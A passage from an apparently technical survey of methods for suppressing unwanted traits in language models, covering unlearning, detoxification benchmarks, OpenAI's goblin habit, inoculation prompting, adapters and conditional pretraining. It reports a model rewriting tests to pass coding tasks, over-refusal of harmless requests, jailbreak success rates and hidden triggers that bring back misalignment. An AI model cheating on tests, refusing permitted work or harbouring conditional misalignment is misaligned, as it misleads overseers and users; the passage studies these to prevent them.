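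After training on the documents, Qwen3.5-9B showed neither trait. The researchers then fine-tuned it on answers that showed only the first trait, such as rubber-duck explanations of science. The second trait also appeared in 49% to 93% of answers to questions designed to bring it out. It never appeared in models that had the same fine-tuning without the documents. Fine-tuning on a similar trait instead of the first, such as liking cats rather than owls, produced the second trait at most 10% of the time.

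To prevent this, Hahm and colleagues applied NPO between the two stages. Another language model wrote 1,000 questions and answers that showed the second trait, and 50 training steps lowered the probability of such answers. When the researchers then trained the first trait, the results were:

| Character | First trait after fine-tuning | Second trait after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Owls and acacia trees | 98% | 0% |
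| Quantum physics and conquest | 99% | 0% |
| Rubber duck and friendships | 100% | 0% |

Quark could not have done this so easily, because the model had not yet produced the fault, whereas NPO can use examples from elsewhere. However, the evaluation was narrow, with ten questions per trait, similar in kind to those in the NPO training. With 100 answers for each character, a fault that appeared in 1% of answers would also have a 37% chance of going unnoticed.

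The main condition is that the developer must know the side effect beforehand, which is why Hahm and colleagues call their result a proof of principle. Finding the side effect may be hard, because the two behaviours need not appear together in any document. When one set of documents linked trait A to trait B and another linked B to C, training on A brought out C in 64% to 100% of answers. Prompting might help find such links, because instructing the model to show the first trait brought out the second in about half of its answers before any further fine-tuning.

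Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* that using NPO to remove one narrow behaviour also changed how models behaved in unrelated areas.

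## Decoding, unlearning and fine-tuning compared on the same toxicity test

Preference training, reinforced unlearning and several decoding-time methods have published results for GPT-2 Large on the same test, in which the model writes 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless web prompts. The teams evaluated the generated text in different years and apparently in different ways. Researchers often copy the results into a single table and rank the methods, but these differences make the ranking less reliable than it looks.

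### The published results

The simplest method in these tables is *domain-adaptive pretraining* (DAPT), which continues a model's ordinary training on one kind of text. The DExperts experiments applied it with clean web text. Liu and colleagues used the Perspective API to select the least toxic 2% of pages, about 150,000 documents or 63 million tokens.

DAPT never shows the model what to avoid. Each step raises the probability of the words in a clean document, and other words, harmless alternatives as well as insults, lose probability only because the total must stay at one. DAPT was also weak at changing a text's tone. After training on the most positive 2% of the pages, the model continued neutral prompts positively 77.24% of the time, compared with 94.46% for DExperts. On prompts that GPT-2 Large had always continued negatively, the figures were 14.17% for DAPT and 36.42% for DExperts.

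The newest results come from LTLA and its predecessor, TRACE. Both steer by estimating how a text will end. TRACE, which Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) introduced in *TRACE Back from the Future*, makes this estimate with a plain hidden Markov model. The table lists the untreated model separately for each paper.

| Method | Paper | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Dist-2 |
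|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated GPT-2 Large | Liu and colleagues, 2021 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| DAPT | same | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, large helpers | same | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |
| Untreated GPT-2 Large | Lu and colleagues, 2022 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| PPO | same | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.80 |
| Quark | same | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.80 |
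| Untreated GPT-2 Large | Weng and colleagues, 2025 | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 | 0.87 |
| DPO | same | 0.180 | 0.026 | 21.59 | 0.76 |
| TRACE | same | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.83 | 0.85 |
| LTLA | Yidou-Weng and colleagues, 2026 | 0.152 | 0.015 | 29.81 | 0.85 |

The three rows for untreated GPT-2 Large differ widely, although the model, the test and the sampling method are supposed to be the same. The toxicity probability halves between 2022 and 2025, and the perplexity in the 2022 paper is less than half that in the other two.

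Yidou-Weng and colleagues list only the newest result for the untreated model, a toxicity probability of 0.254, beside 2021 results for older methods. This comparison makes DAPT appear to raise toxicity, to 0.360, although it reduced toxicity by almost a third in its original experiment. GeDi appears to lower toxicity only slightly, to 0.217, although it originally cut it by more than half.

The 0.254 baseline first appeared in the TRACE paper. Weng and colleagues took most of their baselines from earlier papers, but this figure doesn't match any in those papers, so they presumably measured it themselves. The LTLA paper repeats the figure, and its appendices give training settings and fuller tables but don't explain why the baseline is so low.

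### A wrong conclusion about fluency

Lu and colleagues state that all their baselines except PPO come from the DExperts paper. Their toxicity and variety scores for untreated GPT-2 match that paper, but they list the model's perplexity as 11.31 instead of 25.45. For DExperts and DAPT, they keep the original perplexities of 32.41 and 31.21. As a result, DExperts appears to almost triple GPT-2's perplexity, although the increase in the DExperts paper was 27%.

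The fluency results for story prompts have the same problem, with 12.99 for untreated GPT-2 and 38.11 for DAPT. DAPT is GPT-2 after some extra training on web pages, so a threefold difference is hard to believe.

Different ways of averaging perplexity might be responsible. Two continuations with perplexities of 10 and 90 have an ordinary average of 50, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 30. Liu and colleagues averaged the perplexities directly, and they attributed PPLM's very high figures in the tone experiment to occasional outputs with extreme perplexities. Lu and colleagues' figures would be lower if they averaged logarithms, but they describe the measure too briefly to tell whether they did.

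The mismatch later led to a mistaken criticism of Quark and PPO. Weng and colleagues compared Quark's 12.47 and PPO's 14.27 with their own figure of 25.57 for untreated GPT-2. They crossed out both scores, arguing that such low values often indicate repetitive text. But the matching baseline is 11.31, so both methods made the text slightly more surprising. The text lost only a little variety, with Dist-2 falling from 0.85 to 0.80.

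The criticism has better support for DPO, which Weng and colleagues trained and measured themselves. DPO's Dist-2 was 0.76, compared with 0.87 for the untreated model, and its perplexity was below the matching baseline. Its continuations also had much lower entropy, 39.52, compared with 52.06 for untreated GPT-2 and 52.54 for TRACE.

Copying scores by hand also adds errors. In the experiment on positive tone, the original paper reports a perplexity of 45.83 for DExperts, but Lu and colleagues list it as 25.83.

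### How the grader changed

The most likely reason for the lower toxicity baseline is a change in the Perspective API. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection, whose published scores dated from before September 2020. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although they give it as 49%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way.

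Many of the changes were corrections. The score for a sentence about an Indonesian football club called Semen Padang fell from 0.87 in the old version to 0.01 in the new one, and the score for the harmless opening "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The new version also often reclassified prompts containing words such as "black", "white" and "sex" as non-toxic. Some of the toxicity that methods appeared to remove in 2021 and 2022 may therefore have been harmless text wrongly scored as toxic.

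Results went out of date quickly. UDDIA, a decoding-time method from late 2022, had a published average maximum toxicity of 33.2%. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text a few months later, the figure was 23.6%, which is 29% lower. The figure for untreated GPT-2 fell by a similar 27% between the 2021 and 2025 papers, but Weng and colleagues presumably generated new text, so other differences may also have contributed to that drop.

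Multiplying all the old scores by the same number would not correct them, because rescoring did not shift every method equally. DAPT looked better relative to the other methods after rescoring, and UDDIA looked worse. Rescoring also changed the main toxicity result for 13 of the 37 models in the HELM benchmark, which had been active for only about six months, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

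The choice of prompts also depends on the version of the API. Researchers who selected non-toxic prompts with the 2023 version would have 87,475 to choose from instead of 77,272, and most of the extra prompts would be ones the original researchers had excluded as toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues found that rescoring only the continuations made models seem less toxic than rescoring the prompts as well.

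### Which comparisons hold up

Comparing each method with the untreated model in its own paper removes most of the problem. The toxicity probability falls by 31% with DAPT, 75% with DExperts, 92% with PPO, 93% with Quark, 90% with DPO, and 94% with both TRACE and LTLA. LTLA's large apparent lead over Quark, 0.015 against 0.035, almost disappears. These percentages are still rough, because a change in the grader may not affect treated and untreated text equally. The PPO and Quark figures also rely on a baseline score copied from the year before.

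Comparisons within a single experiment are more trustworthy:

- DExperts removed much more toxicity than DAPT in 2021, with the same grader and the same sampling method.
- Quark did slightly better than PPO in 2022, on toxicity and on fluency.
- TRACE matched DPO at 0.026 in its basic form and reached 0.016 with an additional adjustment during generation. It also kept the text more varied.

Weng and colleagues repeated the comparison with DPO on Gemma 2B, a newer Google model with about two billion parameters. The toxicity probability was 0.23 without treatment, 0.06 with DPO and 0.02 with TRACE. TRACE again preserved more variety. An OpenAI model used as a judge gave the two methods nearly equal scores for avoiding toxicity (4.65 and 4.69) but rated DPO's text more fluent (3.94 against 3.72). The automatic toxicity scores may favour TRACE because TRACE's classifier learned from Perspective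 API scores.

Some conclusions across papers also seem safe. Even if changes to the API had halved every toxicity probability by 2022, DExperts would have scored 0.064, still well above Quark's 0.035. But halving Quark's score gives about 0.018, which is too close to LTLA's 0.015 to show that either method is better.

Human ratings don't depend on the changing grader, but comparing single continuations is too coarse to rank the stronger methods. If DAPT's risk were the same for every prompt, a toxicity probability of 0.360 would mean only about 1.8% of its continuations were toxic. Its tie with Quark on web prompts therefore doesn't show that they are equally safe. Having raters compare the worst of the 25 continuations from each method would be a more sensitive test.

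### What the API's closure means for these results

Anyone who still has the generated text can rank the methods fairly by scoring all of it with the same version of a grader. Pozzobon and colleagues could do this for several methods because other researchers had released the text those methods had generated. The Perspective API closes on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or larger quotas after February.

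*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the API. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training data. Jigsaw retrained the classifier without letting users choose a version, so nobody will be able to verify its scores once the API closes.

Using the same tool for training and testing also hides the tool's mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues cite DExperts as an example of a method whose training labels came from the API, but human annotators labelled its comments. The objection applies more directly to PPO, Quark, TRACE and LTLA, which all learned from the API's scores and have the four largest reductions in toxicity. DAPT trained on the 2% of pages that the API rated least toxic. Since the API tends to overrate the toxicity of African-American English and of text about gay and transgender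 people, those pages probably contained little of either. The test could not detect this omission because it used the same API.

The cut-off of 0.5 is also a convention, because a score of 0.5 does not always mean an even chance that a text is toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a collection in which half the texts were toxic. If the scores were exactly right for such a collection, but a model produced toxic text only 4% of the time, then by Bayes' rule a score of 0.5 would mean a 4% chance that the text was toxic. Only a score of 0.96 would mean an even chance. A small change in the classifier can move many texts across the cut-off.

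Hartmann and colleagues also cite a finding that the API scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation. This might help explain why untreated GPT-2 scored no worse on 1,000-token texts than on short ones in the LTLA paper. If the limit still applied and Yidou-Weng and colleagues submitted each passage whole, the API would have scored little more than the first 100 tokens.

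To preserve some basis for comparison, Hartmann and colleagues released the API's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. Researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts and compare its scores with the API's. The archive has no scores for new text, so a future method's results could not be added to the existing table. The method's developers would have to rerun the older methods and score all the outputs with the new classifier. This is feasible for DExperts because GPT-2 and the trained expert and anti-expert models are publicly available.

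For new experiments, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or classifiers with public weights and a fixed version. They do not consider any existing replacement fully adequate. Detoxify, a popular open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so it inherits that dataset's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service could change without notice, as the Perspective API did. Models such as Llama Guard rely on a written instruction to define harmful text, and researchers would have to publish that instruction with their results.

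### Cost, access and permanence

The toxicity scores don't measure much of what matters when choosing a method. The training times below come from different computers, so only large differences are informative.

| Method | Preparation | Time per token, relative to the base model | Access to the base model | Adjustable afterwards | Stays in released weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPT | About 16 hours | 1.0 | Weights | No | Yes |
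| DExperts | 3 minutes to 16 hours | 2.0 to 3.6 | Token scores | Yes | No |
| PPO | Longer than Quark | 1.0 | Weights | No | Yes |
| Quark | About 100 hours | 1.0 | Weights | Only roughly | Yes |
| DPO | Collect pairs and fine-tune | 1.0 | Weights | No | Yes |
| TRACE | Learn from 10 million generated texts, then 10 seconds per property | 1.1 | Token scores | Yes | No |
| LTLA | Similar to TRACE | 1.14 | Token scores and internal state | Yes | No |

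Which method takes the least total computing time depends on how much text the model will produce. In the original timings, DExperts with large helper models added 0.24 seconds to each short continuation, and training the helpers took about 16.5 hours. Training Quark took about 83 hours longer than that. If the computers were equally fast and produced one continuation at a time, Quark would take less total time after about 1.25 million continuations. A popular service would reach that number quickly, but a researcher running a few experiments might never reach it.

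The ten-second training time that Weng and colleagues report for TRACE covers only the classifier for a new property. The hidden Markov model must first be trained on up to 320 million tokens of generated text. This initial training makes sense for a developer who wants to control many properties. The researchers used the same hidden Markov model to imitate 76 characters, with about 300 question-and-answer examples and three seconds of training for each. They also combined two classifiers, without retraining either, to produce text that was both political and non-toxic.

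An outside developer can use DAPT, PPO, Quark or DPO only if they can change the model's weights. DExperts and TRACE need only the model's token scores, while LTLA also needs access to its internal state. That extra access barely improved LTLA's toxicity results, so TRACE may be the better choice for outside developers if a company provides enough token scores.

Decoding-time methods are also easier to adjust. Weng and colleagues traded fluency for lower toxicity by changing a setting in TRACE that is much like DExperts' alpha. Quark's adjustment is coarser. One could put a lower reward token before the prompt, but this would steer the model toward text it has learned to associate with lower rewards.

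Fine-tuning has the advantage when a developer releases the weights, because the correction is part of the download. DExperts, TRACE and LTLA leave the base model unchanged, so anyone who downloads it can run it without the correction. Further training can still bring toxic behaviour back in a fine-tuned model, deliberately or by accident. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can enforce either kind of control, because users cannot switch it off.

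### Training-free methods on newer models

Almost all of these comparisons use GPT-2. In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) tested training-free methods on four instruction-following models from 2023 and 2024. They measured how often the models refused harmful requests, which is a different problem from writing insults after a harmless prompt. Only two of the 27 earlier papers they surveyed had used RealToxicityPrompts, so newer research on such methods has largely moved to other tests.

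They did not test DExperts but tested ROSE, which uses a similar subtraction. ROSE runs one model with an ordinary prompt and with a reverse prompt that encourages bad answers, then makes the tokens favoured under the reverse prompt less likely. The table compares ROSE with a plain safety instruction in the system prompt. The last three columns give scores on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

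| Model | Harmful requests refused, no method | With safety instruction | With ROSE | Knowledge, no method | With safety instruction | With ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 67.5% | 90.0% | 82.5% | 55.6% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 98.5% | 100% | 99.0% | 23.7% | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 90.5% | 97.5% | 83.0% | 45.4% | 28.4% | 28.5% |
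| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 88.0% | 97.5% | 70.0% | 63.8% | 55.7% | 48.8% |

The instruction produced more refusals than ROSE on all four models, and ROSE reduced refusals on both Llama 3.1 models. Si and colleagues suspect that the reverse prompt does not get these models to give unsafe answers. DExperts would have the same problem if its anti-expert did not write toxic text, because the subtraction can only remove a tendency that the anti-expert has. A fine-tuned anti-expert may therefore work better than a reverse prompt on models that strongly resist bad instructions.

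Si and colleagues say that methods acting on a model's output generally have little effect on its usefulness. This was true of DoLa, another method they tested, which contrasts different layers of one model, but not of ROSE, which lowered the 70-billion-parameter Llama's knowledge score by 15 percentage points. The Llama 2 scores are hard to interpret because even the unmodified model scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

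ROSE had some advantages over the instruction. It raised the share of correct answers to misleading questions by 3 to 14 percentage points on all four models. It was also more effective against AutoDAN, which automatically writes prompts that trick models into answering. On the smaller Llama 3.1, ROSE reduced the success rate of these attacks from 71.0% to 21.5%, while the instruction reduced it only to 52.5%. The instruction could also make a model far too cautious. With it, Llama 2 refused 91% of a set of harmless requests, up from 40%.

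ROSE slowed generation considerably. On Llama 2, the average answer took 19.31 seconds with ROSE, compared with 8.62 seconds without it and 8.45 seconds with the instruction. Some of the increase came from longer answers, but ROSE also took twice as long per token. Its peak memory use was only about 4% higher, because both prompts use the same model.

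## OpenAI's goblins, a rewarded habit that spread beyond its setting

In late 2025, OpenAI's chat models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors, whatever the subject. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this habit to a reward meant for one optional personality.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar in conversation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since that model's launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. Neither increase looked alarming at the time.

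The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's system prompt asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. The personality accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" that the model had written during reinforcement learning with its other answers to the same tasks. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with these words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

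This reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but during training the words also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. With made-up numbers, if the rate rose from 1% to 10% with the prompt, it would have risen from about 0.01% to 0.1% without it. The habit could therefore spread everywhere and still be concentrated in one personality.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then use some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which reinforces the habit. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that the model overused references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most of its mentions of frogs were legitimate.

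The evidence that the reward encouraged the habit is fairly strong, because OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks. It is less clear how much the reused answers contributed, because OpenAI reports no experiment that trained one model with them and another without.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI used four remedies, which act at different points:

| Remedy | What it acts on | What it leaves unchanged |
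|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026 | The system prompts users can choose | The model's weights |
| Removing the reward that favoured creatures | Later reinforcement learning | Answers the model has already written |
| Filtering out training examples with creature words | Later training data | Models that have already trained on them |
| Adding an instruction to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | The prompt in one product | The model's weights |

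Mentions of goblins and gremlins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had that personality. OpenAI's employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so the company added the instruction.

The Codex instruction, which Willison (2026) reproduces, forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless this is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. OpenAI has published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for people who like the goblins. OpenAI gives no figures for how well the instruction works.

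OpenAI does not mention an unlearning objective or an anti-expert in its account. Either method could probably target a verbal tic easily, since a program can find the word and penalise it, but a blanket penalty would also discourage the word when someone asks about folklore. The instruction makes an exception for relevant mentions. Removing the reward and filtering the data also address the cause, which correcting the finished model would not.

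### Goblins in a controlled experiment

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied when such a habit spreads. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on answers that always mentioned a goblin. They used a different system prompt in each training run, then tested the model under other prompts.

When Qwen learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. It mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under the training prompt and 39.4% under others. The habit was mostly limited to the training prompt when that prompt was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. The goblin rate was then 61.9 percentage points higher under that sentence than under other prompts.

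Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how far a prompt moves the model from its default character. They averaged the model's internal vectors under each prompt and measured how far that average was from the one with no system prompt. Across 120 fine-tuned models, behaviour learned under more distant prompts tended to stay more confined, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

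By this account, OpenAI's goblins should have stayed mostly with the Nerdy personality. Earlier training may be one reason they did not. When Zhao and colleagues trained the goblin habit first with no system prompt and then under a character prompt, the rate under other prompts was 68.0%, compared with 0.4% without the first stage. Much of this came directly from the first stage, which produced a rate of 46.4% by itself. In a fairer test with two different habits, they trained the goblin habit with no system prompt, then taught the model to confirm users' wrong answers under a character prompt. The gap between that prompt and others was 7.4 points, compared with 20.7 without the goblin training.

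Large developers also train in many stages, so something similar could have happened at OpenAI. But these experiments used example answers that all contained the word, while OpenAI's model learned the habit from a reward that merely favoured the word.

Zhao and colleagues also found a way to confine a habit. They added a KL penalty that compares the new model with the original under a prompt that is not the training prompt:

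loss = −log P(y | training prompt, x) + KL( P₀(· | no system prompt, x) ‖ P(· | no system prompt, x) ).

The first term teaches the behaviour under the training prompt, and the second discourages any change when there is no system prompt. With this penalty, Qwen's goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0%. A developer could use the penalty without knowing which habit to look for. The penalty would not remove a habit that the original model already had, and GPT-5.5 might already have had the goblin habit if OpenAI had applied the penalty late.

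### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Two papers introduced a stranger remedy, *inoculation prompting*, in October 2025. The developer asks the model to show the unwanted trait during training and leaves the request out afterwards, so that the model shows the trait only when asked.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example, the model later answered other questions in English, but often still in capitals. When they used an instruction about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish without the capitals.

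In a second experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. After training with the Spanish request placed before only the Spanish answers, the model answered in French and never in Spanish.

The proposed explanation is that training changes a model less when the model already gives the text a high probability. The push on a token's logit is one minus the token's probability, as in gradient ascent but in the opposite direction. If the request raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.02 to 0.95, the push falls from 0.98 to 0.05, so the model learns little about Spanish. The request doesn't make capital letters more probable, so the model still learns to use them.

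If this is right, a good inoculation prompt should already bring out the trait before training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this by measuring how strongly each candidate prompt elicited the trait before training and how well it prevented the trait afterwards. The two measures had a correlation between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. The exception was code that cheats on tests. None of the prompts made an untuned Qwen 2 model write such code, yet inoculating with them still reduced the cheating it learned.

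Wichers and colleagues also tried the method on toxic text. They trained the same Qwen model on about 24,000 replies from a Reddit debating forum, chosen for being both persuasive and abusive. Four of the five inoculation prompts led to less harassment than ordinary training followed by a safety instruction at test time. The fifth, which asked for a reply that would trigger a moderation system, did not, perhaps because it described the abuse only indirectly. More strongly worded requests, such as one for a "very mean and disrespectful" response, worked better than milder ones.

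Small changes in wording can have a large effect. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

The method can also limit *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three training sets that cause this. The broad misalignment became much rarer, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour, perhaps because the line described only the broad trait.

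This distinction may explain why two reinforcement learning results seem to disagree. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 75% to 90% reduction in the misalignment that follows from cheating on training tasks, measured in Anthropic's production training. Zhao and colleagues measured the cheating itself, in a small Qwen model that could pass coding tasks by rewriting the test. Under an ordinary programming prompt, inoculation lowered the cheating rate only from 49.8% to 42.7%, while their own KL penalty lowered it to 0.2%. In reinforcement learning, unlike training on fixed examples, the model also writes its own training answers, so asking it to cheat can give it more cheating to learn from.

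OpenAI's Nerdy prompt looks a little like an accidental inoculation, because the reward for creature metaphors applied only when the prompt was present. But the part OpenAI has published includes an instruction to use playful language and no mention of creatures, so it probably did not make goblins much less surprising. An explicit request for goblins would have been a better inoculation, but nobody at OpenAI knew to include one. Inoculation, like using NPO against a known side effect, requires the developer to name the trait beforehand.

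### Compared with Quark's reward tokens

Neither of the 2025 papers cites Quark, but like Quark, both of their methods put a marker in front of bad text during training so that the model associates the text with the marker.

| | Quark | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Marker in front of bad text | A new token, such as r1 | A request in ordinary words |
| Source of the marker's meaning | Contrast with better texts during training | What the model already knows |
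| What the developer needs | A grade for every text | A description of the trait |
| Prompt after training | Includes the best reward token | Leaves the request out |
| Access to the marker after release | The developer can delete the token | Anyone can type the request |

Wichers and colleagues draw a similar contrast with CTRL and other methods that train on labelled text.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new "quarantine" token to a model with 120 billion parameters. They gave the token a meaning by training the model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave in quarantine mode and behave well elsewhere. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in the system prompt.

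Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not seen the documents. On broader tests, misalignment fell from 41% to 17%. Using a new token has the advantage that the developer can prevent the model from writing it. But ordinary inoculation prompting suppressed the risky advice better with far less preparation, and the new method did not work reliably on models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Prompts similar to those used in training also brought back some misalignment, even without the token.

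### Prompts that bring the trait back

Plain inoculation prompting has the same problem. Tan and colleagues inoculated models while training them on insecure code, and found that the system prompt "You write secure code" could still bring out broad misalignment. They distinguish inoculation from unlearning for this reason.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found such triggers with three training sets. The inoculation prompt predictably brought the misalignment back, but so did harmless prompts of a similar form and even prompts with the opposite meaning. The problem was usually smaller when the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning, but it did not disappear.

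How closely a prompt matches the inoculation prompt in theme or wording only roughly predicts whether it will bring back the unwanted behavior. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the strongest triggers produce internal states similar to those the inoculation prompt produces, and that this similarity predicts a trigger's strength better than similarity between the texts.

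Diluting the bad examples can hide a trait in a similar way. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the usual test. When a system prompt told it to put its answer in a Python template, the rate was 22.3%. A developer who filters out most examples of a habit should therefore also test the model on prompts that resemble the remaining examples.

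Inoculation can have other drawbacks. Wichers and colleagues found that it made two of their six test models more likely to misbehave when asked to. Preliminary experiments also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training, perhaps because the model gradually stops interpreting the request in its ordinary sense.

### Clean examples and removable adapters

One weakness of inoculating every example is that the model never sees the wanted behaviour without the request. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, address this with *stratified inoculation prompting*, which works as follows:

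1. Find a small set of training examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. In the main experiments this was 5% of the data.
2. Repeat these clean examples until they fill 25% of the training run.
3. Put varied prompts in front of them, including neutral instructions, unrelated text and sentences that forbid the unwanted trait.
4. Put the inoculation prompt in front of everything else.

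In a run of 10,000 examples, for instance, 500 clean examples would each appear five times. In all six combinations of models and traits, the unwanted trait leaked less than with ordinary inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait. Repetition explained only part of the improvement, since ordinary inoculation with the same repeated examples also improved, but not as much.

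Leakage rose substantially when examples with the unwanted trait ended up in the clean group by mistake, but mistakenly inoculating a few clean examples hardly affected it. A developer should therefore leave doubtful examples out of the clean group, even if the group becomes very small. A clean group of only 1% still reduced leakage when its examples were repeated.

The inoculation prompt can still bring out the trait, so Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tested a password. They trained the model to show the trait when the inoculation prompt came with a specific password, and to behave well when the password was wrong or missing. Other passwords had much less effect. A company could then remove the correct password from users' requests.

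A prompt doesn't work as an inoculation if the model won't or can't follow it. Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights. They first train the adapter on the unwanted trait alone. They then attach it to the model, freeze it, and train a second adapter on data that contains both traits. Since the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. Finally, they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

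The first adapter resembles an anti-expert because both are trained only on bad examples. Unlike an anti-expert, it is not used when the finished model generates text, so it does not slow generation.

One experiment trained a model on French text written in a letter-shifting cipher, aiming to teach it French but not the cipher. The model did not know the cipher, so it could not write in it on request. All three versions of the adapter method worked reasonably well, even though the training data contained no plain French words, but inoculation prompting failed to keep the model from learning the cipher. The adapters also suppressed hate speech in a model that refused to write any when asked, where a prompt is again useless because of the refusal.

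The simplest version left far fewer unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting did, but it also lost more of the wanted trait. Two other versions, which let the model adjust how strongly the first adapter acts, kept more of the wanted trait but had weaker suppression. One of them also left several unexpected triggers. Averaged over nine experiments, the adapters gave the best trade-offs, but Riché and colleagues note that the uncertainty is too large to say by how much.

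### Control labels from the start of training

All these repairs come after most of a model's training. *Conditional pretraining* instead adds labels to the original training text, so the model learns from the start to write differently under different labels. CTRL's control codes are an early example, and later researchers labeled pieces of training text as good or bad.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why an explicit label could help. An ordinary model has to guess from the preceding text what kind of document it is in. If f is the kind of document, the probability of the next token is

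P(v | text so far) = Σ P(v | text so far, f) · P(f | text so far), where the sum runs over all kinds f.

Suppose there are only two kinds of text, encyclopedia articles and forum posts, and that an insult has a probability of 0.001 in the first and 0.05 in the second. If the text so far makes a forum post 10% likely, the probability of an insult is about 0.006. A few chatty sentences from the user might raise that 10% to 90%, which would raise the probability of an insult to about 0.045. With the label fixed at "encyclopedia", it would stay near 0.001, because the user's sentences could no longer change the guess about the kind of text.

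Two labels would be too crude for most purposes. Castillo and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal state into features that people can often interpret, and grouped 7,208 of these features into 844 controls. They gave each segment of training text a list of controls that were present and some that were absent. A separate part of the model processes this list and passes it to the part that generates text. The text cannot change the list, so a user's prompt cannot directly overwrite the controls.

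The researchers also spliced together pieces of different documents, which makes the preceding text less useful for predicting what comes next and encourages the model to rely more on the controls. When nobody sets the controls, the model predicts them for the next segment.

They could steer their three-billion-parameter model about as well as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and it resisted prompts designed to undo the steering much better, although it had trained on less than 5% as many tokens. A smaller version also did better on both measures than an ordinary model of matching size and training, so the separate controls probably explain much of the performance.

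The method requires training a new model from scratch, so it would not have helped with GPT-5.5. Castillo and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining, so their experiments don't show whether a habit rewarded under one control setting would stay confined to that setting during reinforcement learning.

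## Where control fails on new prompts, new speakers and repeated sampling

Control over unwanted text often works on the prompts its developers tested but weakens on other subjects, in other dialects or when someone asks the same question many times. OpenAI's goblins, by contrast, were a habit that spread beyond the setting where training had rewarded it.

### Product reviews, film reviews and the rest of the web

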